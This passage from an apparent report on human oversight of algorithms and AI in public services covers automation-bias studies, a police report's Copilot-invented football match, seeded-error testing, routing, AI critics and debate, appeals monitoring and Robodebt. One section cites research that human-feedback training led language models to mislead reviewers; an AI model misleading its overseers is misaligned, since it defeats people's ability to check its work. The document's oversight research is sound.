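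The other 22%, about 9,500 disagreements a year, may have been more informative. Because of the swap, officers with good judgement should have tended to correct the score upwards for prisoners and downwards for everyone else. Someone who sorted the disagreements by those two groups might have seen the pattern.

### A football match that never took place

Police officers in Birmingham had a much simpler error to catch. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, a safety advisory group, which advises the city council on such events, heard from West Midlands Police and recommended that no away fans get tickets. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report and said the group would use it to reconsider the question.

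The report, dated 24 October, listed a match against West Ham in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but no such match took place. A police interviewee told inspectors that the false entry came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter to the home secretary from the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, lists it as one of eight inaccuracies.

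People may have introduced many of the other errors. The report put the number of Dutch police at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam at 5,000. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police had recorded one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

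The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes confidential evidence that some of the main claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also began with a question to Copilot. Senior officers later repeated this inaccurate information to the advisory group and to the committee, which concluded that the force had failed to do even basic checks.

The officers had almost everything they needed to review the claims. They had official Dutch reports on the disorder and eight days between the meeting and the report, and anyone could have looked up whether West Ham had played Maccabi. The force's leadership also approved the report. But some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, whose commander took no part in preparing the report. Cooke also found confirmation bias, since the claims fitted what officers already believed about the fans, but he found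 no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

Senior officers may not have known that there was any AI output to review. The chief constable told inspectors and MPs that his force hadn't used AI for the report. He later wrote to the MPs to apologise, saying he had understood that the match came from a Google search, according to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Despite the headline, he blamed Copilot for the invented match, not for the ban, which the group had recommended eight days before it received the written report.

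A rule that officials must check AI outputs would have done little here unless somebody had labelled the text as AI-generated, because once a colleague pastes it into a report, it looks like any other text.

The police complaints body, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff. It is looking at an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

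### Why the results differ

| Setting | What reviewers could compare the output with | How visible the error was | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare calls (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the county's records | Often visible to someone who read the records | Corrected many low scores but fewer high ones |
| Dutch experiments (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | Other evidence that contradicted the prediction | Visible as a conflict | Trusted an algorithm no more than an expert; members of the public favoured advice that fitted a stereotype |
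| Greek teachers (Dolan) | A checklist of right and wrong answers | Plain | Corrected harsh scores less when they came from AI |
| Dutch probation (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) | The file and their own interviews | Almost invisible in one case | Agreed with the score 78% of the time |
| West Midlands Police (Cooke) | Dutch reports and football records | Plain to anyone who checked | Let the invented match through |

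The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In Allegheny County they compared workers' decisions with a recalculated score, in the Dutch experiments they compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, and in Greece they measured the distance from a correct grade. The Dutch finding of no automation bias and the Greek finding of some can therefore both be correct.

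How officials respond to an algorithm also depends on the task. In their review of earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as flying a plane or making a diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer at the time. Studies of forecasting more often find the opposite problem, in which people see an algorithm make a mistake and then ignore its predictions even when they are better than their own. Every forecasting model is sometimes wrong, so a single error is weak evidence that a model is bad. A caseworker who remembers one honest claimant with a high fraud score may distrust later scores without good reason.

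Officials can catch a visible error only if they look at the information that reveals it. The hotline workers learned about each family from the call, so during their normal work they could notice when the score conflicted with what they had heard, and then check the records. The police could have checked whether the match was correct just as easily, but nothing in preparing the report led them to do so. This difference in their work may matter more than any difference in their ability.

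The direction of the error also seems to matter, though not consistently. Greek teachers were less willing to correct an AI score that was too harsh, and hotline workers were worse at correcting risk scores that were too high than ones that were too low. However, an American study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found nearly the reverse. When officials in Maryland miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high and, for violent offences, to follow those that were too low.

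None of these studies varied the workload, so they can't show how much it matters. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they expect to answer for their decisions. The hotline workers had time to read the records. If the county doubled each worker's calls, the 2016 and 2017 results would be a poor guide to how well they would resist a wrong score.

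### Green's case against oversight rules

A weak safeguard can do harm if people believe it is strong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

Some of the policies restrict decisions made by a machine alone. A department can get around such a rule by having an official sign off on every decision. Other policies leave the final decision to an official's discretion, but people often use discretion badly. When London police tried live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have made the opposite mistake with risk scores, often overriding recommendations to release defendants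 before trial. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. They generally expect reviewers to understand the system and to weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust incorrect predictions more. Automation bias also persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

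Green's larger complaint is that rules requiring human review make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a department worries that a fraud model is too inaccurate to use. If it adds a reviewer who catches few of the errors, its decisions will be nearly as inaccurate as before, but it can cite the reviewer when criticized. Green thinks the department should improve the model or stop using it, because a system that nobody would trust without frequent overrides isn't fit for the job.

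Green finds the same problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score, COMPAS, when sentencing people, provided that the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He argues that the court therefore should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough to influence a sentence, but relying on judges' discretion let it avoid the question.

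He also warns that such rules move blame from the leaders who chose the system to the official who failed to catch its mistake. The West Midlands case only partly fits this pattern, because the IOPC is investigating both a member of staff, over the AI searches, and the former chief constable, for possibly failing to ensure that anyone scrutinised the document properly.

For high-stakes decisions, Green proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and give evidence that any planned human review works. The agency would publish this justification and start using the system only after public review and approval. Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers and leave the algorithm in charge.

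Allegheny County is the obvious counterexample to Green's view of reviewers. He acknowledges that its staff overrode many errors, but sets this against other evidence that wrong advice makes experts' judgements worse. The county's experience shows that case review can work with trained staff and good records. The policies make a stronger claim than this, and requiring a reviewer by law doesn't provide the training or the records.

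Some of the overrides counted against officials may have been reasonable. A score usually predicts one thing, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, while the official has to consider other things too. Hotline workers, for example, had to consider recent investigations and what the caller had told them. An override can therefore improve the decision even if it makes the prediction less accurate. This is a fair defence of discretion in general, but it doesn't excuse treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score.

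Before adopting a system, an agency can run a trial using cases with known answers or, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, have officials test the system on real applications for a limited period. This addresses another objection, that an agency may struggle to prove its reviewers are effective before it has a system for them to review, since evidence from other places may not apply to its own staff and cases.

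## Methods that help non-experts find errors

Telling officials to check AI outputs more carefully does little if they can't see the evidence or don't know how many errors they miss. A department can instead change how officials check, for example by planting known mistakes among real cases or by having officials record their own view before they see the system's output. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from airports, hospitals and psychology laboratories, so a benefits office would need to test them on its own staff.

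### Three oversight roles

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into at least three roles, because the person who can correct one output usually can't see a pattern across thousands of them. The examples in this table apply their roles to AI-written summaries of benefit interviews.

| Role | Who might do it | What the person needs to see | What the person can do |
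|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | The summary beside the recording, before anyone acts on it | Correct or stop that summary |
| Systemic | Service manager with an analyst | Corrections from every team, the system version, and results from a random sample | Have the system changed, or change how staff use it |
| Compliance | Data protection or contracts officer | The legal duties, the contract, test results and complaints | Require the supplier or the department to fix a breach |

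The roles depend on one another. For example, when a caseworker adds the same missing fact to three summaries in a week, the manager will learn of it only if the caseworker reports it or the software records the corrections. One person can also hold two roles.

Gaube and colleagues tried a form for documenting these arrangements on four uses of AI. For a hiring system, the form showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. Finding such problems through documentation is useful, but the researchers did not measure whether the form helps anyone catch more errors.

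They also break monitoring into steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A department can fail at any of these steps, and each failure calls for a different remedy. For instance, links to a recording make information available, but they don't show whether anyone uses it.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principles of this method to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

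The US Federal Aviation Administration began installing a system for testing baggage screeners at large airports in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Software inserted a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spotted it pressed a button and learned that it was fictional. If the screener missed it, the conveyor belt stopped and the screener got a message about the miss. Each unit cost $40,000 to $50,000, including the X-ray machine.

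In an office, the main cost would be staff time:

1. Staff choose the mistakes that would do the most harm, such as a wrong rent or a missing disability.
2. They take AI outputs that two people have already checked against the evidence, and change one detail in each. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a similar procedure for scientific work, also starts by establishing the answer independently.
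3. They mix the altered outputs into ordinary work, along with some checked outputs that they leave alone.
4. After each review, the software reveals the seeded error and restores the correct version, so that the mistake can't affect a claimant.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. In the same period they catch 90 real errors, which a second person confirms. If seeded and real errors are equally hard to spot, the 90 are about 60% of all real errors, so there were about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 and the reviewers missed about 60. Because this catch rate is based on only 50 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 125 and 195.

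The estimate can be less accurate when reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose they caught 23 of 25 seeded wrong amounts but only 7 of 25 seeded omissions. If the 90 real errors they caught were 60 wrong amounts and 30 omissions, estimating each kind separately gives about 65 wrong amounts and 107 omissions, or 172 errors in total. Most of the missed errors would then be omissions, which the overall catch rate of 60% doesn't show.

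Planted and real errors often differ in how hard they are to spot. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure a real skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. If the same is true in the office, and reviewers catch only 45% of real errors, their 90 corrections imply 200 errors instead of 150.

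Some planted threat images are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it planted a rent of £9,000 a month as a test error.

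Omissions are harder to plant well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The AI models caught the first set too easily for the test to be useful. To make it harder, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Deleting a line from an AI-written summary is easy, but choosing one that matters requires knowing the service well.

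A test of reviewers also needs correct cases, because someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure called d′ (d-prime), which shows how well reviewers tell correct outputs from wrong ones, separately from how readily they reject. It converts the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs rejected into distances on the normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs scores 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A colleague who catches 80% but rejects 20% scores about 1.7, since she catches more errors mainly by rejecting more of everything. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.25, so a test of that size couldn't reliably rank the two.

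Scoring individual reviewers takes many seeded cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a first indication, but an average of 214 were needed where a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. If an official reviews 30 outputs a day and 2% contain seeded errors, she sees three a week and takes 33 weeks to reach 100. A small office can use this method to measure how well its team as a whole finds errors, but it shouldn't discipline individuals over the results.

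Seeding can also make reviewers better at finding errors. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and planted examples make those things less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for particular letters among similar ones. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted examples and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise noticeably. In another, students searched for two letters but only one appeared among the planted examples, and they got no better at finding the other. Reading a case file is very different from searching for a letter, but seeding only wrong amounts may likewise train reviewers to find wrong amounts and not other errors.

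### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

An official reads the evidence and records a provisional answer before the software shows the AI's answer. She can then change her answer, and the software keeps both versions. Dutch probation officers, by contrast, saw the OxRec score before giving their own answers.

The evidence suggests that recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

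*To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first or making them wait for the AI's answer. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A department that chooses software based on staff satisfaction could easily pick a design that leaves staff more likely to accept wrong advice.

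Officials can check an AI system by making their own decision before seeing its output. This method suits decisions that an official can make from the file in a few minutes. It makes little sense for an AI-written summary of an hour-long interview, because the official would have to write her own summary first and the tool would save no time. It also helps little with risk scores, because her unaided estimate of 40% is no easier to verify than the model's 34%.

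Auditors can use the saved answers to see whether the AI's advice helped. Suppose officials change their minds in 200 cases after seeing the AI's answer, and a check against reference answers shows that 120 changes were improvements and 80 were mistakes. The department then knows that the advice helped overall and has 80 files in which the AI misled officials.

### Links from each statement to its source

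If a summary states that a claimant pays £650 in rent, a link can open the tenancy agreement at the right line or play the ten seconds of the interview in which she mentioned it. At 15 seconds each, a reviewer can check 12 statements in three minutes. A link to the start of an hour-long recording is much less useful because the reviewer has to search for the relevant passage.

Links to sources seem to help non-experts find errors more than explanations do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them, and relied less on the wrong answers when it gave sources.

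In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) cites a Stanford analysis that helps explain such results. Explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to scrutinise the answer. An official who has to approve 80 summaries by the end of the day has little reason to open 12 links in each.

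A link can also lend a false statement credibility if nobody opens it. The model may cite a real tenancy agreement that gives a different rent from the one in the summary. Links can't reveal omissions either, because a fact missing from the summary has no link. Software could partly make up for this by highlighting the parts of the recording that no statement links to, pointing the caseworker to the five minutes when the claimant talked about her health.

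### Enforced sign-off

With enforced sign-off, the software doesn't release an output until a named official confirms having checked it. Ontario's medical note-taking products lacked this step. Sign-off takes only a few seconds per case and creates a record of who approved each output, which an investigator may need later. It also prevents an output from going out by default because nobody opened it.

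It is much less clear whether a checklist helps anyone find more errors. Surgery offers a large but imperfect comparison. Ontario's hospitals introduced safety checklists for surgical teams and reported that teams completed them for nearly every operation. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations before and after the change at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Surgical checklists may well work where teams use them carefully, but the high completion rate did not show that teams had used them carefully.

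Reviewers may also sign off confidently after doing the wrong kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A caseworker does something similar when she reads a summary for spelling and tone and then marks it "checked".

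A better confirmation screen requires details that officials can only get by opening the evidence. Before releasing a summary, the official might have to enter the date on the tenancy agreement or select the health conditions that the claimant mentioned. The questions need to vary, or staff will learn to find the one detail they need and skip the rest. The department can then insert deliberate errors to test whether the new screen helps staff catch more of them or only takes longer.

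The timing of sign-off also matters for agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its final output, so they need to supervise while it works. If an official reviews a certificate only after the agent has issued it, she can only try to undo the effects of any error. She should see the proposed action and the information behind it before the agent acts, at least when the action is hard to reverse. If she had to approve every minor step, she would probably start approving them without checking.

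### Routing some outputs to a person

Most departments can't afford to have a person check every output carefully. With routing, software sends an output to an official if the case is sensitive or the AI's confidence score falls below a threshold, and lets the rest through without review. This can work well if the score separates doubtful outputs from sound ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that using an AI's confidence to choose between its ratings and people's ratings made fact-checking more accurate than relying on either alone.

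But the score can be useless even when the system is no less accurate. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that MPs asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. She tried eight reasonable setups of the model and compared each one's results with labels from human coders. One setup included worked examples in the instructions, for instance, and another asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

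Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight setups, flagging any output that scored below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the setup.

| | Default setup | Setup with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of labels not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Wrong labels that the rule would flag (calculated from the rows above) | About 240 of 365 | About 6 of 378 |

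In the default setup, the rule would have sent reviewers about two-thirds of the wrong labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it would have sent them almost none, but a manager who looked only at accuracy would have thought the two setups equally good. At six minutes a review, a service producing 10,000 outputs a month would need 360 hours of checking in the default setup and nine hours with step-by-step reasoning.

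The routing was hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the flagged errors officials would have corrected. The score was also imperfect, because when the model reasoned before answering, Yorke's software may have read the score from a point before the final label. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A similar flaw could go unnoticed in a real office, where staff might welcome the shorter review queue it produced. Yorke tested only one model on one task, and she counted a label as wrong whenever it differed from the human coders' choice. Some of those labels may have been defensible, since an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial trouble could reasonably count as crime or as social welfare.

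Another routing rule is to run several versions of a system and send people only the outputs on which the versions disagree. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed on 908 questions. Their label matched the human coders' label on 79.0% of these, so agreement was some guide to correctness. On the other 191, the human coders gave a different label. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and this rule misses any mistake that all of them make.

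Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A department that compares suppliers only on accuracy could miss the extra wages it would pay for review.

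Deliberately planting errors can test the whole review process, including both software and human checks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the planted errors that get past both the automated monitor and the human reviewers. It cites as a precedent American rules under which laboratories test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. If software flags 70% of planted errors and officials catch 60% of those, the process catches 42%. An office that planted errors only among the flagged outputs would report 60%. The paper also suggests timing each stage from the original action to the repair, because a surge of flags can leave a serious error waiting in a queue.

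### AI critics and debates

An official may have the evidence in front of her and still not know enough to judge an AI system's answer. A second AI system can help by criticising the answer, for example by pointing out that a summary gives the rent as £650 when it is £560 in the tenancy agreement. She doesn't have to trust the critic, because she can check the agreement.

AI critics also raise false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code, partly using bugs that people had inserted. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and raised fewer false alarms. These reviewers could read code, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who lack expertise in the task.

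Using a critic from a different supplier may help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different models tend to catch different errors, although it tested them with planted errors, so it couldn't measure how often they objected to something that was right.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. This is meant to make false claims easier to expose, because each model has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with modern language models. The models debated questions about a story that they could read but the human judges couldn't, and software checked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

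That task suited debate unusually well because every question had one right answer, the story contained the evidence, and the judges could rely on the quotations. A dispute about whether someone is fit for work may have none of these features.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a harder subject in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate did about 10% better than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views on the subject and about 5% for sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong.

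Other kinds of AI help have made people less careful. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and evidence it had found, they judged better how far to trust it. This suggests that a critic would help a caseworker more by putting two conflicting figures side by side than by giving a verdict on which is right.

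None of these experiments used benefit claims, case files or decisions by public officials. The closest were those in which people judged claims about public health, but these people had no claimant in front of them, no targets to meet and no responsibility for the result.

Persuasive wrong answers are the greatest danger. Developers often train language models on people's ratings, which rewards answers that look right to the raters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the same pressure could fill AI-generated research with mistakes that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of training made models no better at the tasks tested, but people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions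 and 18 on programming tasks.

In a benefits office, a simple rule that sounds fair often gives the wrong answer because an awkward exception applies. A debate between two models might bring out the exception, but if both have learned the same outdated rule, they will argue about the claimant's circumstances and never question the rule. The official would then be more confident in the wrong answer than if she had seen no debate, and less likely to ask a colleague who knows the current rule.

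Regular help may also weaken the skills that officials need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to help spot growths, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall. A department can check for the same problem by switching the critic off for some of its seeded cases and comparing catch rates on those cases from year to year.

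## Appeals, complaints and audits by members of the public

A claimant who gets a wrong decision has a reason to check it and may have a payslip that shows the mistake, so her check doesn't depend on the department deciding to plant errors or commission an audit. If she wins an appeal, the department corrects her case and gets a clue that other cases may be wrong too. Australia's Department of Human Services received hundreds of such clues about its Robodebt scheme but kept it running for about three years after the first ones.

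### Appeals, complaints and overrides as data

A department can't learn much from a bare count of the appeals it lost. For each appeal, it should record:

- the date of the original decision, and the version of any system that contributed to it
- the type of decision, the office, and circumstances such as self-employment
- the claimant's reason for appealing
- the result, including cases that the department conceded or dropped before a hearing
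- why the decision changed, such as new evidence, a staff mistake, a software fault or a misreading of the law.

The date of the original decision matters because appeals can take months. If a supplier updates a model in March and the resulting reversals arrive between June and October, a chart by hearing date will make the connection hard to see. Dropped cases matter because a department is most likely to drop the ones it expects to lose. In Michigan, people accused of benefit fraud took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to find that the case was over, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A log of judges' rulings alone would omit those cases.

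Complaints cover things that people can't appeal, such as a chatbot's answer or a long delay. A manager should compare them with the amount of work done, since 60 complaints about 10,000 decisions is twice the rate of 60 about 20,000. Overrides, where officials depart from a system's recommendation, add cases that the claimant never questioned. A sudden fall in overrides needs an explanation as much as a rise does. If the override rate drops from 8% of cases to 2%, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading the files.

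Reversal rates vary partly by chance. Suppose a department usually reverses 10% of appealed decisions and receives 200 appeals a month. It should expect about 20 reversals, but it might get 15 one month and 26 the next with nothing wrong. The standard error, which measures how far the rate typically strays by chance, is the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. A rate more than three standard errors (about 6.4 points) above normal would exceed about 16.4%, which means at least 33 reversals. Chance alone would produce that in about 0.3% of months, or roughly once in 28 years, so the manager should look for a cause.

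This limit catches large changes quickly and small ones slowly.

| True reversal rate | Chance that one month's figure crosses the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 13% | 9% |
| 16% | 45% |
| 20% | 91% |

If the true rate rose to 13%, the department would wait 11 months on average for a warning. Pooling a year's 2,400 appeals lowers the limit to about 11.8%, so a rate of 13% would stand out. Eight months in a row above the usual rate can also be a warning, because that would happen by chance in only about one in 250 eight-month periods.

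An overall reversal rate can hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose 20 of the 200 appeals come from self-employed claimants, and the department reverses ten of those instead of the usual two. With 18 reversals among everyone else, the total is 28, or 14%, which is under the limit. Yet ten reversals among the 20 self-employed claimants would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 months. But a manager who checks 30 groups every month will get a false warning about once a year, so the manager should first look at the files when there is a warning about one group.

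A review of decisions reversed on appeal can be quick. Someone reads the reversed cases, sorts them by reason and then checks a random sample of similar decisions that nobody appealed. If the same fault appears in the sample, the department should find everyone affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to ask.

A single reversal is sometimes enough to justify this effort. If a tribunal finds a department's method unlawful, its reasoning may apply to everyone on whom the department used that method, so there is no need to wait for 33 such rulings.

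### People who never appeal

People who appeal aren't a random sample of claimants, so a reversal rate of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of all decisions are wrong. A claimant appeals only if she receives the decision letter, suspects a mistake, knows that she can appeal and is willing to spend months on it. Suppose 1,000 people get wrong decisions. If 70% read the letter, half of those realise that the decision is wrong and a fifth of those appeal, the department will receive 70 appeals and hear nothing about the other 930 mistakes.

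The people harmed most by a wrong decision may be the first to drop out of the appeals process. Someone who loses her home after her payments stop may never see the letter explaining why, and someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to open it. A person with savings and a relative who knows the law can appeal a much smaller mistake. A department that ranks its problems by the number of appeals will therefore tend to fix the ones that affect people who are better able to appeal.

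A steady reversal rate can also be misleading. Suppose a new system has a serious fault from its first day, and tribunals reverse 40% of the appealed decisions every month. If a manager sets the normal range from the first year's figures, at about 30% to 50%, no month will fall outside it because the baseline already includes the fault. She needs a comparison from outside the system, such as the reversal rate before its launch or a sample of cases that officials decide again from the evidence.

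### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used a simple calculation, not machine learning. According to an overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the earnings people declared each fortnight with the totals their employers gave the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high.

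Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then had no work for 13 fortnights and correctly declared no earnings while on benefits. The software would average her wages over all 26 fortnights, giving A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits. Her debt would be A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing. Anyone with her payslips could find the mistake in a few minutes.

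Government lawyers were the first to notice the problem with averaging, before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly earnings. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, also had reservations about the lack of testing. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new law was needed.

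The signals became much stronger when the online system fully launched in September 2016. The department went from having staff review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. By that Christmas, newspapers were carrying many reports of people who could disprove their debts, and the country's main welfare charity body had written to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. The department's figures for late January 2017 showed that 76% of people who had been through the online process had debts based on averaging.

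Frontline staff could see the problem too. In January 2017 the head of the department told staff that it had not changed how it calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, who worked for the benefits agency Centrelink, replied that somebody was misleading the department head, The Canberra Times reports. The Royal Commission later found that Taylor was "absolutely correct", according to the Goulburn Post.

The tribunal decisions were the clearest evidence. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that, by the Royal Commission's count, in 431 cases from 2016 onwards the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the debt was based on averaging. In another 114, it accepted averaging without considering the laws that might forbid it. The department therefore lost 79% of the decisions that dealt with averaging. One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled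 against the department five times in 2017.

The department corrected the debts in these cases but kept averaging income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but those hearings would have been public, whereas the first-level decisions stayed private. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. According to Crikey, an expert council that used to watch for patterns in such decisions had lost its funding in the 2015-16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

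Few of the people affected reached a tribunal. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 700 for each of the 545 tribunal decisions on averaging. Most of the others had little chance of building a case. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and the department asked for payslips up to five years old after its website had told people to keep them for six months. It sent letters to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Anyone who didn't respond was likely to get a debt based on averaging, so people who were hard to reach were at high risk of a wrong debt and unlikely to appeal it.

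The Commonwealth Ombudsman could have stopped the scheme in 2017. He investigated whether it was lawful, but he relied on the two departments for documents and explanations. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) concludes that a senior official at the Department of Social Services intentionally misled him. (The Commission did not refer her to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.) In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report to answer critics who had noticed the fault, so the failed investigation did more harm than no investigation would have.

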